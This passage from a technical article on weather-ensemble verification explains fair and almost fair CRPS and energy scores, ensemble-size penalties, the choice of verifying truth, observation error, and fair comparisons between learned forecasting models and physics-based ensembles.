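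In a calibrated ensemble the spread term equals the average score, so the expected score with M members is (1 + 1/M) times its value for an infinitely large ensemble. The score is therefore 12.5 per cent worse with 8 members and 2 per cent worse with 50, which puts the 8-member ensemble about 10 per cent behind the 50-member one. ECMWF gives the same rate of convergence for the CRPS of a reliable ensemble.

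Landry and colleagues provide a test of this formula. They generated ensembles of different sizes with one trained post-processing model, then used the energy score to compute each ensemble's skill relative to a 51-member ensemble.

| Members | Reported skill | Skill expected from 1 + 1/M |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.895 | −0.471 |
| 4 | −0.278 | −0.226 |
| 16 | −0.043 | −0.042 |
| 32 | −0.012 | −0.011 |
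| 64 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 128 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 256 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

From 16 members upwards, the formula explains almost the whole change, so any calibrated model would show the same steady improvement up to 256 members. The results for two and four members are worse than the formula predicts. No single value of the spread term fits them together with the rest, so something other than the number of independent draws must have affected them.

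The penalty can also change the ranking of two forecasts. In the wind study by Schuhen and colleagues, the 35-member error-dressed ensemble had an energy score of 2.19 m/s and the 8-member copula-coupled ensemble had a score of 2.33 m/s. Both had nearly flat rank histograms. If both were calibrated and their members were roughly independent draws, dividing each score by 1 + 1/M gives 2.13 and 2.07 m/s, which reverses the ranking.

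The penalty is proportional to the spread, which gives developers of small ensembles a reason to make them too narrow. In the earlier example, where the ensemble's centre has normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the expected uncorrected CRPS is lowest when the members' standard deviation is 0.96 °C for 50 members, 0.79 °C for 8 members and 0.38 °C for 2 members.

### Fair scores

A score is fair if its expected value is best when the members are random draws from the true distribution, however few members there are. Leutbecher and Baran trace the idea to Fricker and colleagues, who in 2013 assumed independent members and reliable forecasts. In 2014, Ferro dropped the reliability assumption and extended the idea to exchangeable (statistically interchangeable) members.

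To make the energy score fair, the evaluator averages only over pairs of different members:

$$\mathrm{ES}^{\text{fair}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\|x_m-y\|-\frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\|x_m-x_j\|.$$

With one component, this is the fair CRPS. For independent draws, its expected value is ES_∞ for any M of at least two. An evaluator can convert an uncorrected score by subtracting its spread term divided by M − 1.

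The correction works for vectors without any change, because the derivation above uses only the fact that a member's distance from itself is zero, which is also true of Euclidean distance. Zambon and colleagues used a size-corrected energy score for their Swiss station forecasts in 2025. In their 2026 comparison of training scores, Lang and colleagues write out the fair energy score, citing Ferro's 2014 paper, and use it for both training and evaluation. Landry and colleagues used the uncorrected energy score in 2025, writing that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed a fair score for several variables.

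In the earlier wind example, the members were (0, 0), (3, 4) and (6, 8) m/s and the outcome was (3, 4). The mean member error was 3.333 m/s. The distances between members, over all ordered pairs, add up to 40. Dividing by 2 × 3 × 2 instead of 2 × 9 raises the spread term from 2.222 to 3.333, so the energy score falls from 1.111 to 0.

A score of zero seems too generous for an ensemble in which two of the three members missed by 5 m/s. Rearranging the formula shows where it comes from. The fair score is the average, over all pairs of different members, of

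$$\tfrac12\bigl(\|x_i-y\|+\|x_j-y\|-\|x_i-x_j\|\bigr).$$

This is half the extra distance in going from one member to the other via the outcome instead of directly. It is never negative, and is zero whenever the outcome lies on the straight line between the two members, as it does for every pair in the example. We can therefore learn little about a small ensemble from its fair score on a single day. The correction removes the bias from the average over many days, but it doesn't remove the noise.

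### Degeneracy and the almost fair CRPS

The fair score can be zero even when one member is badly wrong, which is a problem in training. Suppose all members but one equal the outcome exactly, and the last one is wrong by a distance d. The mean member error and the fair spread term are then both d/M, so the score is zero however large d is. Training on this score therefore does not push the network to correct the last member, whether it is wrong by 1 °C or by 100 °C.

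Exact matches would be rare if computers stored numbers with unlimited precision. But developers often train networks with 16-bit numbers or fewer to save computing time, and rounding makes matches more likely. To avoid the problem when training AIFS-CRPS, Lang and colleagues introduced the almost fair CRPS, a weighted average of the two versions:

$$\mathrm{afCRPS}_\alpha=\alpha\,\mathrm{CRPS}^{\text{fair}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CRPS}.$$

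They set α to 0.95, so the stray member now adds 0.05d/M² to the score, a small amount but enough to pull the member back. They also compute the score as a sum of nonnegative terms, similar to the pairs above, because subtracting two large and nearly equal averages would lose accuracy at low precision.

The almost fair CRPS keeps 5 per cent of the original size penalty. This reduction matters because the training ensembles had only four members for the 1° version of the model and two for the 0.25° version. In the normal example with two members, the expected uncorrected CRPS is best when the ensemble's standard deviation is 62 per cent too small. With the almost fair CRPS, the best standard deviation is about 5 per cent too small.

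The fair energy score has the same degeneracy, but a whole forecast field is much less likely than a single value to match the outcome exactly. That may be why the 2026 comparison used the fully fair energy score alongside the almost fair CRPS.

### Members that are not independent draws

The correction treats the members as a random sample. In *The concept of exchangeability in ensemble forecasting*, Bröcker and Kantz (2011) consider this description too narrow for real ensembles and suggest that exchangeability may be more versatile. Members are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable members can still depend on each other.

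The fair score remains valid under some kinds of dependence between members. For example, all the members of a physics-based ensemble may be too warm on the same day because they share an error in the analysis. The fair score still estimates what an unlimited ensemble from the same starting conditions would score, as long as the members are independent draws given those conditions.

The correction clearly fails for quantile-based ensembles. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and a post-processing method issues the 10, 20, … and 90 per cent quantiles of exactly this distribution as its nine members. The first member is always the coldest, so the members are not exchangeable. They are also evenly spaced in probability, whereas random draws would leave gaps and clusters. The best attainable expected CRPS is 0.564 °C.

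| Nine members | Uncorrected CRPS (°C) | Fair CRPS (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0.627 | 0.564 |
| Evenly spaced quantiles | 0.573 | 0.518 |

The quantiles represent the distribution better than random draws do, so their uncorrected score is only slightly above the optimum. The fair score subtracts a penalty that applies to random draws but not to quantiles, so the result is 8 per cent better than a perfect forecast could achieve. Landry and colleagues compared their model with two networks whose members were quantiles, and left both out of their spread-error plot because such members are not exchangeable.

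The members of a lagged ensemble are not exchangeable either, because they start at different times. It is also not obvious which unlimited ensemble's score the fair score would estimate, since extra members could be either older forecasts or forecasts started between the existing start times.

Multi-seed ensembles combine members from several copies of a network that developers trained separately, from different random starting weights. Members from one copy are exchangeable with each other but not with those from another copy. If each copy supplies a fixed number of members, the ensemble is more evenly balanced than a random sample from the combined distribution, and the fair score overcorrects. For two copies that supply half the members each, the fair score is too low by

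$$\frac{b-w}{4(M-1)},$$

where w is the average distance between two draws from the same copy and b is the average distance between draws from different copies. With 64 members, and b 10 per cent larger than w, this is less than 0.1 per cent of a calibrated ensemble's score. The error grows when the copies differ more or supply fewer members.

An evaluator can avoid it by estimating w and b separately, using only pairs of different members for w, and then combining them in the proportions of the unlimited mixture. *Predictive verification for the design of partially exchangeable multi-model ensembles* (Ben Bouallégue, Ferro and colleagues, 2019) covers the general problem of ensembles that combine several models.

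### Post-processing that couples the members

A more serious failure occurs when a correction method adjusts each member using information about the others. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, by Christopher Roberts of ECMWF, shows this first with a simple linear method that multiplies the ensemble mean by a factor b and each member's departure from that mean by a factor c, so all the corrected members depend on the same sample mean.

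Roberts applied the method to artificial forecasts that were already perfectly calibrated, so the correct result was to leave them unchanged (b = c = 1). The predictable signal and the unpredictable noise both had a standard deviation of 1. The middle two columns below show the values of c and the scores obtained by choosing b and c to minimise the expected fair CRPS. The last column follows from applying the same b and c to an unlimited ensemble.

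| Members used for fitting | Factor c | Fair CRPS at that size | CRPS in an unlimited ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.37 | 0.446 | 0.725 |
| 10 | 1.23 | 0.556 | 0.573 |
| 50 | 1.04 | 0.564 | 0.565 |
| No correction | 1 | 0.564 | 0.564 |

With three members, the correction appears to improve the score by 21 per cent, but in a large ensemble it makes the forecasts 29 per cent worse. The apparent gain arises because members lie close to their own sample mean. In a sample of three, a member's squared distance from that mean averages only two thirds of the variance. Stretching the members away from the mean therefore multiplies the distances between them by the full factor. It increases their distances from the outcome by less than it would for independent members, and this difference appears as skill in the fair score.

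Minimising the uncorrected CRPS is less harmful here, but it doesn't solve the problem. It keeps the spread in line with the error, yet with three members the corrected forecasts have only 69 per cent of the variance of the outcomes.

Roberts then tested two neural networks on ECMWF's forecasts of weekly mean temperature up to six weeks ahead. The ensemble transformer shares information between members, while the trajectory transformer processes each member separately and shares information between its lead times. The networks had nearly the same design, and Roberts trained both on forecasts for 1959 to 2017 by minimising the fair CRPS.

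The ensemble transformer trained on nine members had a slightly lower fair CRPS than the trajectory transformer, but its spread was about 20 per cent larger than its error. When it was trained on three members, its fair CRPS was much lower, but its spread was 2.8 times its error, and both were about ten times as large as in the raw forecasts. The trajectory transformer gave almost the same results with three and nine members, and its spread matched its error.

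The gain also did not carry over to larger ensembles. After Roberts removed the average biases, the ensemble transformer's nine-member forecasts seemed clearly better than the raw ones in weeks two to six, but its 100-member forecasts seemed worse. The larger ensembles covered only 24 start dates, against 288 for the smaller ones, but the result agrees with the theory. The trajectory transformer adds limited skill, since most of its benefit came from removing biases, but it helps show that the coupling between members is the likely cause.

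The warning applies to any method that changes a member according to the statistics of the others, but not to AIFS-CRPS, whose members run independently after training. If members are coupled in this way, an evaluator should check the spread-error relation and repeat the test at the ensemble size that users will receive.

### Two questions and two estimators

An evaluator may want to know the quality of the ensemble that users receive, or of the distribution from which its members come. The uncorrected score measures the quality of the ensemble. Because users have to make decisions with the members they have, scoringrules treats the ensemble itself as the forecast by default. This implies that the outcome can never fall outside the range of the members. A user who fits a smooth distribution to the members should score that distribution instead.

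The fair score is the one to use for the second question, provided the members are independent draws. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) recommends correcting for ensemble size when the ensembles compared differ in size, or when the underlying distribution is of interest. ECMWF's *Ensemble verification and extreme events* also advises using fair scores to rank ensembles, because an uncorrected score can favour a system that gives good probabilities with its current number of members but would give bad ones with a different number.

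Fair and uncorrected scores can rank two models differently. Suppose model A has 50 members and a fair CRPS of 1.00 °C, while model B has 8 members and a fair CRPS of 0.95 °C, and both are calibrated. Their uncorrected scores are 1.02 and 1.07 °C. Users are better off with A's ensemble today, but a forecasting centre that can run 50 members of either model should choose B.

That centre can also estimate the score at any planned size m by adding the fair spread term, divided by m, to the fair score. For B with 50 members, this gives 0.95 + 0.95/50, or 0.97 °C. Developers can therefore save computing time by running experiments with eight members and still predict the score of the full ensemble.

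*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) uses the uncorrected CRPS to evaluate Google's latest learned ensemble, which has 64 members from two separately trained networks. The paper's reasons are that the members of a multi-seed ensemble are not independent draws from one distribution, and that the uncorrected score better reflects the forecasts users receive. The second reason is stronger. If each network supplies half the members, the error that their lack of independence causes in the fair score is probably far smaller than the 1.6 per cent penalty in the uncorrected score.

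They made an exception for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, of which they had downloaded only 48 members, without the control, and scored these with the fair CRPS. This favours the physics-based ensemble by about 1.6 per cent if both ensembles are calibrated, because only WeatherNext 3's score includes a penalty for limited ensemble size. Estimating each score at the ensemble's operational size would have reduced the difference to about 0.4 per cent. Rasp and colleagues note that the two versions of the score differ little for ensembles of around 50 members.

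During training, however, WeatherNext 3 generates only two members at a time. The developers therefore used the fair CRPS, because the uncorrected version would have strongly favoured too little spread. They also made the members differ more in real forecasts than in training by using dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's connections. Both members share the same dropout pattern in training, but each gets its own in a real forecast. The extra spread compensates for the network making larger errors on new weather than on the weather it was trained on.

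### The size effect in the MAE

The MAE of the ensemble median also depends on M, for a different reason. The median of a few members is a noisy estimate of the distribution's median, and this noise adds to the error. For a calibrated normal forecast with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the expected values are approximately:

| Members | MAE of the median | Uncorrected CRPS | Fair CRPS | Uncorrected CRPS/MAE | Fair CRPS/MAE |
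|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.846 | 0.564 | 0.866 | 0.577 |
| 8 | 0.862 | 0.635 | 0.564 | 0.736 | 0.654 |
| 50 | 0.810 | 0.575 | 0.564 | 0.710 | 0.697 |
| Unlimited | 0.798 | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0.707 | 0.707 |

An eight-member ensemble has an MAE about 6 per cent higher than a 50-member ensemble drawn from the same distribution. This is less than the 10 per cent difference in the uncorrected CRPS, but enough to change the ranking of two similar models. The mean member error is not biased by ensemble size.

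The last two columns show that the ratio of 0.707 for a calibrated normal forecast holds only for large ensembles. With eight members, an uncorrected ratio of 0.736 is expected and doesn't indicate a wrong spread. Dividing a fair CRPS by the MAE of a small ensemble instead gives a ratio below 0.707, because only the numerator is free of the size penalty. The physics-based ICON ensemble at the Swiss stations had 11 members and a ratio of 0.82 with a size-corrected score. The expected ratio for a calibrated ensemble of that size is about 0.66, which strengthens the case that the ICON ensemble's spread did not match its errors.

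An evaluator can remove the effect of ensemble size from the squared error of the ensemble mean by subtracting the ensemble variance divided by M. The absolute error of the median has no similarly simple correction, because the noise in the median depends on the shape of the distribution. In practice, the evaluator can instead draw random subsets from the larger ensemble, compute the MAE of each subset's median, and compare the average with the MAE of the smaller ensemble.

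## How does the choice of verifying truth change the comparison?

Propriety concerns how the expected scores of different forecasts compare when the outcomes come from one distribution. If an evaluator scores one system against ERA5 and another against a different analysis, the outcomes come from two distributions, Q₁ and Q₂, and propriety does not determine whether S(P₁, Q₁) should be lower than S(P₂, Q₂). Even a perfect forecast has an expected score of S(Q, Q), which is lower when the truth is smoother because a smooth field has less unpredictable variation.

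Suppose the unpredictable part of tomorrow's temperature at a grid point is the sum of two independent components, a large-scale one with a standard deviation of 0.8 °C and a small-scale one with a standard deviation of 0.6 °C. The total standard deviation is then 1 °C. A detailed analysis contains both components, and a smooth analysis contains only the large-scale one. Ensemble A samples both components, and ensemble B samples only the large-scale one. Both ensembles have many members and the same, correct median.

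| | Detailed truth | Smooth truth |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS of ensemble A (°C) | **0.564** | 0.458 |
| CRPS of ensemble B (°C) | 0.570 | **0.451** |
| MAE of either median (°C) | 0.798 | 0.638 |

The two ensembles' scores differ by less than 2 per cent when both are verified against the same truth, whichever truth is used. If the evaluator instead scores each ensemble against the truth that resembles it, B appears 20 per cent better in both CRPS and MAE, even though the medians are identical.

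Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *HealDA*, describe an extreme case in which every ensemble member and the verifying truth equal the climatological mean. The CRPS is then zero, so climatology would count as a perfect forecast. Scoring a model against its own analysis is standard practice for physics-based models, but Gupta and colleagues consider it misleading for learned systems, which tend to produce blurry analyses.

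### The HealDA study

HealDA, which Gupta and colleagues at NVIDIA, NOAA and MITRE presented in January 2026, is a neural network that produces an analysis directly from observations, without the short-range forecast that a conventional analysis uses. It takes data from satellites, weather balloons, aircraft, buoys and surface stations over a 24-hour window that ends three hours after the analysis time, and produces a global state at a resolution of about 1°. The researchers trained it to reproduce ERA5 for 2000 to 2021 and tested it on 2022.

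They then ran existing learned models without retraining, starting them from HealDA's analyses and, separately, from ERA5. Their main tests used 16-member ensembles from FourCastNet 3. They compared these with ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble, which starts from its own perturbed analyses. For all the headline scores, they computed the fair CRPS on an equal-area grid of 49,152 cells, with ERA5 as the truth.

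FourCastNet 3 lost at most 12 to 18 hours of lead time when it started from HealDA instead of ERA5, and it trailed the physics-based ensemble by less than 24 hours. The error curves ran almost parallel, so the loss came mainly from a larger initial error rather than faster error growth.

Gupta and colleagues also scored the same forecasts against HealDA's analysis. For specific humidity at 700 hPa, the CRPS of all three ensembles improved by the equivalent of 12 to 24 hours of lead time. HealDA's humidity fields are smoother than ERA5's, so they contain less small-scale detail for a forecast to miss. For geopotential at 500 hPa, the scores stayed the same or became slightly worse. Large scales dominate that field, and HealDA's version has more small-scale noise than ERA5's.

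Scoring each system against its own truth can change the order of the systems, whereas a gain that they all share need not. Forecasts started from HealDA scored worse against ERA5 than those started from ERA5 for most variables and heights. When Gupta and colleagues scored each set against its own analysis, the HealDA forecasts appeared up to about 20 per cent better for some temperatures and humidities in the upper troposphere and lower stratosphere.

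Huracan, another learned system that forecasts from observations, has published CRPS values only against its own analysis. Its one-day score for temperature at 850 hPa is about 0.28 K. That is 26 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble's 0.38 K against ERA5, but only 10 per cent better than the same ensemble's 0.31 K against ECMWF's own analysis. Neither comparison validly ranks the two systems, because Huracan's score uses a different truth from both of the ensemble's scores, and the test years also differ.

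### Different starting states

Developers often start ERA5-trained models from ERA5 and also score them against it, so these forecasts have no error at lead time zero. The physics-based ensemble starts from ECMWF's operational analysis, so it has an error against ERA5 from the start.

Brenowitz and colleagues give this initial error as 30 m at 500 hPa and say the effect is an order of magnitude smaller from day 2 onwards. The unit is probably a mistake, because Gupta and colleagues list an initial difference of 26 m²/s² in geopotential, or less than 3 m in height.

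Their CRPS values for the physics-based ensemble in 2022 show how quickly the effect fades:

| Variable | One day, ERA5 | One day, own analysis | Five days, ERA5 | Five days, own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopotential at 500 hPa (m²/s²) | 23.9 | 21.0 | 115 | 114 |
| Temperature at 850 hPa (K) | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Temperature at 2 m (K) | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Using the ensemble's own analysis lowers the score for geopotential by 12 per cent at one day and 1 per cent at five days. Independent errors add as squares, so a fixed difference of 26 m²/s² between the analyses would raise a root-mean-square error from 39 to 47 m²/s², but from 279 only to 280. For temperature at 2 m, the reduction is still 10 per cent at five days, because forecast errors grow much less and the two analyses still differ at the valid time, whatever initial state the forecast used. The lower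 scores are not necessarily the correct ones, since an analysis shares some errors with the model used to produce it.

ERA5 also uses observations made after its nominal time, which a real-time forecaster would not have. Its states for midnight and noon UTC use observations up to nine hours later, and those for 06 and 18 UTC use observations up to three hours later. Gupta and colleagues found that FourCastNet 3 gained three to six hours of lead time when it started from ERA5 at midnight or noon rather than at 06 or 18 UTC. They therefore compared HealDA with ERA5 at 06 and 18 UTC, when both use observations up to three hours later. Withholding these later observations from HealDA raised the CRPS by about 3 per cent.

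### A common truth can still favour one system

Gneiting and colleagues consider a comparison cleanest when all the models start from the same analysis and that analysis also serves as the truth. When the starting analyses differ, they suggest scoring every model against both. They did this for 2020, using potential CRPS to compare ECMWF's high-resolution forecast with the ERA5-started versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The models generally ranked in the same order under both truths for sea-level pressure and wind speed, but not for 2 m temperature.

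They also found evidence that using separate truths sometimes does little harm. They compared each learned model's skill when ERA5 was both the starting point and the truth with its skill when ECMWF's operational analysis was both. In 29 of 30 cases, the two values differed by no more than 0.018. Both analyses come from ECMWF, and the grid was a coarse 1.5°, so neither truth was much smoother than the other. The remaining case was Pangu-Weather's one-day temperature forecast, with skills of 0.843 and 0.865. Although these differ by only 0.022, the error relative to climatology is 16 per cent larger in one than in the other.

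The choice of verifying truth affects the comparison even when all the forecasts start from the same analysis. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares 2022 land temperature forecasts from the physics-based ensemble with those from the operational versions of GenCast and FGN, all started from ECMWF's operational analyses. Against the operational analysis, FGN's three-day CRPS was 25 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble's and GenCast's was 17 per cent better, and both learned ensembles seemed well calibrated. Against ERA5, their lead was much smaller and they were strongly underdispersed. The ensemble members were the same in both tests, so an ensemble's measured calibration depends on the truth used to verify it.

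The operational analysis has a resolution of 9 km, compared with 31 km for ERA5. Google fine-tuned both learned models on the operational analysis, so they reproduce temperature patterns over mountains that ERA5 smooths out. Those patterns improve the models' scores when the operational analysis is used as truth and worsen them when ERA5 is used.

The disagreement is greater for extremes. Wessel and colleagues counted a record whenever the temperature exceeded ERA5's maximum for 1979 to 2017 at the same place, month and hour. ERA5 had 622,799 records in 2022 and the operational analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. FGN's three-day Brier score for records was 24 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble's against the operational analysis, but worse against ERA5. For 2020, they tested a version of GenCast trained on ERA5 alone, which beat the physics-based ensemble against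 ERA5 but did worse against the operational analysis.

Wessel and colleagues then checked the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 stations, on which neither operational learned model had trained directly. FGN was 10 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble at forecasting records three days ahead. This result supports their view that the operational analysis is the more reliable of the two analyses, although both use station data as input.

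### Observation error and the size of a grid box

Station measurements avoid the choice between analyses, but they have errors of their own. In *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, Ferro (2017) points out that proper scores then favour good forecasts of the observations rather than of the truth, and that the scores vary with the quality of the observations.

Measurement error at a station can make a perfect ensemble look underdispersed. Suppose a large ensemble forecasts the true temperature perfectly, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the station adds an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.75 °C. The observed temperature then differs from the ensemble mean with a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.75²), or 1.25 °C. The ratio of spread to error is 0.8, and the ensemble's 90 per cent interval contains only 81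 per cent of the observations. The mean member error is 1.277 °C, which is larger than the mean distance between members, 1.128 °C.

| | Against the truth | Against the station |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS, correct spread of 1 °C | **0.564** | 0.713 |
| CRPS, spread widened to 1.25 °C | 0.572 | **0.705** |
| MAE of either median | 0.798 | 0.997 |

A developer who tunes the ensemble on station data would therefore make it too wide for the true temperature.

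The distortion is largest at short lead times, when the spread is small. With the same station error, a perfect ensemble with a spread of 0.5 °C has a spread-error ratio of 0.55, while one with a spread of 3 °C has a ratio of 0.97. An ensemble that is calibrated at every lead time would therefore seem badly underdispersed at first and then seem to improve each day. Kocsis and Baran found this pattern in station wind forecasts, and observation error could explain part of it. Rasp and colleagues note that noise in wind observations makes the initial error large relative to its later growth.

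Observation error also affects the dependence that the energy score measures. If the unpredictable parts of two stations' true temperatures have a correlation of 0.8, independent station errors of 0.75 °C reduce the observed correlation to 0.51. An ensemble with the correct correlation then appears too strongly correlated.

Even a perfect thermometer's reading would differ from the forecast, because a station measures one point, while a model value represents a grid box many kilometres across. Some of this difference acts like random noise, but some is systematic, as when the station lies in a valley below the model's smoothed terrain. Temperature typically falls by 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, so a height difference of 300 m produces a bias of about 2 °C. Rasp and colleagues adjusted temperature forecasts for this height difference, which helped the coarser forecasts most.

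### Correcting for observation error

The simplest remedy is to add a random observation error to every member before scoring. *Properization* (2018) shows that the CRPS remains proper with this change, provided the error is additive and independent and has a known distribution. It also shows that an earlier way of adjusting the CRPS for observation error was improper. In the example, perturbing the members gives the correct ensemble a score of 0.705 °C and the widened one 0.710 °C, which restores the right order. For the energy score, each member needs a vector of errors with the same correlations as the real observation errors.

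Perturbing the members does not bring the correct ensemble's score back to the 0.564 °C it would have received against the truth. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* warns that a proper score can rank forecasts incorrectly when they are verified against observations with different levels of noise. Guaranteeing a correct ranking in that case requires an unbiased score, whose expected value is the same as it would be without noise. For squared error, subtracting the variance of the observation error removes the bias.

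Ferro gives a general method for outcomes that fall into categories and proposes corrected versions of the Dawid–Sebastiani score for numerical ones. For a yes-or-no event with forecast probability f, let r₀ be the probability that the observer reports an event that did not happen and r₁ the probability that the observer misses one that did. The corrected Brier score for a report y, which is 0 or 1, is

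$$(f-y)^2+\frac{r_y\bigl[(f-y)^2-(f-1+y)^2\bigr]}{1-r_0-r_1}.$$

Suppose f is 0.8 and both error probabilities are 0.1. The corrected score is −0.035 if the observer reports the event and 0.715 if not. When the event really happened, these reports have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the expected score is 0.04, which equals the ordinary Brier score against the truth. A single corrected score can be negative, and only the average is meaningful.

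Wessel and colleagues applied a version of this correction to their heat extremes, taking each analysis in turn as the truth, and the learned ensembles scored better both times. The formula above assumes that the report does not depend on the forecast once the truth is given. That assumption generally fails when the event is a continuous quantity crossing a threshold, so their version lets the error probabilities vary with the forecast. The resulting score is still unbiased but no longer proper. The correction also becomes unreliable when r₀ + r₁ is close to 1, because the denominator is then close to zero.

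All these methods need a good estimate of the observation error, which is not always additive. *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018) also covers multiplicative errors, which grow with the quantity measured.

### Regridding and resolution

Moving forecasts or the truth to another grid usually smooths them. The unpredictable temperature described earlier has a large-scale variance of 0.64 and a small-scale variance of 0.36. If the small-scale parts are independent between neighbouring cells, averaging 16 cells, as in going from a 0.25° grid to a 1° grid, reduces the total variance from 1 to 0.6625. For a calibrated ensemble with normal errors, the CRPS, the MAE of the median and the area-weighted energy score of a large field then each fall by 19 per cent, even though the forecast has not improved.

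Interpolating a coarse ensemble to a finer grid makes it look underdispersed, even if it was calibrated on its own grid. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four surrounding points. At the centre of those points, each member keeps only a quarter of its small-scale variance, while the fine-grid truth keeps all of it. The spread falls to 0.85 °C, against an error of 1 °C.

Brenowitz and colleagues recommend reducing all models to the coarsest resolution available, which tests them on the scales they share. Rasp and colleagues instead interpolate coarser forecasts to the resolution of the truth, because they think this best represents actual forecast skill. In their evaluation, WeatherNext 3 beat its predecessor on every surface variable when they interpolated the older model's 0.25° forecasts to a 0.1° grid. On points common to both grids, 0.5° apart, it still won but by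 less, so part of the lead came from finer resolution.

Evaluators should regrid every ensemble member to the chosen grid before scoring. Averaging scores from the fine grid is not equivalent, because the error of a regional average depends on how errors at different points vary together. Evaluators should also exclude points where the pressure level is underground, such as 850 hPa over Tibet, because ERA5 fills these with extrapolated values.

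Two copies of the same analysis can also differ. Rasp and colleagues scored WeatherNext 3 against ECMWF's operational analysis, converted directly to 0.25°, but scored AIFS ENS against a copy that had first been converted to that model's coarser grid. They report that this difference meaningfully affects the scores. A similar problem arose for the physics-based ensemble because one archive stores its forecasts at reduced resolution. Rasp and colleagues estimate that this added about 0.02 K to the ensemble's CRPS for temperature at 2 m.

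## When is a comparison between learned models and NWP ensembles fair?

A comparison may still be unfair even when an evaluator verifies both forecasts against the same data and accounts for ensemble size. Developers can train a learned model on the same score used to evaluate it, whereas a physics-based model does not minimise any particular score. Most comparisons also use raw NWP output, although weather services correct it statistically before they publish a forecast.

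### Training on the score

The objection about training is sound for single forecasts, because a learned model can be trained to predict the mean or the median, whichever the evaluator's score favours. HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast, instead simulates one possible course of the weather.

The objection is much weaker for ensembles. Gneiting and colleagues point out that all strictly proper scores favour the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated, and that physics-based ensembles are arguably designed to produce such forecasts too. Training a model on the CRPS therefore aims at the same ideal forecast as training it on the logarithmic score.

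But no model reaches that ideal, and the training score influences which errors remain. Suppose two developers can't tell the settled days, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, from the unsettled ones, with 1.5 °C, and must issue the same normal distribution every day. The developer who minimises the CRPS chooses a standard deviation of 0.94 °C, and the one who minimises the logarithmic score chooses 1.12 °C. Each gets the better result on their own score, but their CRPS differs by only 0.6 per cent (0.601 against 0.604 °C).

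GenCast provides a more direct test, because its developers trained it to remove noise from weather fields rather than to minimise the CRPS. In the land temperature comparison by Wessel and colleagues, it still led the physics-based ensemble by 17 per cent in three-day CRPS. That is about two thirds of the 25 per cent lead of WeatherNext 2, the operational version of FGN, which Google trained on the CRPS. Both learned ensembles also led on the energy score and the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which neither was trained on. Wessel and colleagues take the energy score as evidence of better spatial structure, but the score responds so weakly to dependence that more accurate forecasts at individual places could produce the same result.

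Training on a score can also leave faults that the score hardly measures. WeatherNext 3 is trained mainly on the CRPS at individual points, and Rasp and colleagues found hexagonal patterns in its members that follow the network's internal mesh. These patterns are most severe in the precipitation and station forecasts. In the station forecasts, a member may also be too warm or too cold across the whole globe, and this bias changes abruptly every six hours. A pointwise CRPS hardly detects these artefacts because the ensemble's quantiles are largely free of them.

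### Post-processing both sides

Wessel and colleagues tested the second objection by correcting the physics-based ensemble with ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), a common post-processing method. EMOS replaces the ensemble members with a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of the ensemble mean, here with a seasonal adjustment, and whose variance is a linear function of the ensemble variance. They fitted EMOS separately for each grid cell and lead time on forecasts from 2018 and 2019, then applied it to forecasts from 2022.

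The correction improved the three-day CRPS by 14 per cent. That is more than half of WeatherNext 2's lead over the raw ensemble and most of GenCast's lead. Comparing learned models only with raw NWP output therefore greatly overstates what users would gain.

Learned forecasts can be corrected in the same way, but in this test they were not. However, the models had been fine-tuned on the operational analysis, which served as the truth, and this has some of the same effect as post-processing. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth and refitted EMOS to it, the corrected physics-based ensemble had a better CRPS than either learned ensemble. EMOS fitted to the operational analysis did not improve on the raw ensemble when ERA5 was the truth. A fair test has to allow every system to be adapted to the same truth.

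WeatherNext 3 raises the same issue, because one of its outputs is trained directly on station measurements. At stations that Rasp and colleagues had kept out of training, this output's CRPS for temperature was up to 40 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble's at short lead times. The physics-based forecasts were adjusted only for the station's height, so a weather service would also obtain some of this improvement by post-processing them.

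### Potential CRPS

Gneiting and colleagues designed potential CRPS to answer both objections for single forecasts. It applies the same statistical correction to every model and then scores the corrected forecasts. The correction, isotonic distributional regression, turns each single forecast into a distribution. These distributions have the lowest average CRPS possible under the condition that a higher forecast never leads to a lower distribution.

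Suppose a model has forecast the temperature at one place on four days:

| Forecast (°C) | Outcome (°C) | Fitted distribution | CRPS (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| 12 | 15 | 13 or 15, equally likely | 0.5 |
| 14 | 13 | 13 or 15, equally likely | 0.5 |
| 16 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The regression handles each threshold separately. For 14 °C, it marks each day 1 if the outcome was at most 14 °C and 0 otherwise, which gives 1, 0, 1 and 0 in order of increasing forecast. The probability of an outcome at or below the threshold must not rise as the forecast rises, so the regression pools the second and third days, where the values rise from 0 to 1, and gives each a probability of one half. Repeating this for every threshold produces the distributions in the table. Their average CRPS, 0.25 °C, is the model's potential CRPS. Climatology, which gives all four outcomes equal probability every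 day, would score 1.44 °C.

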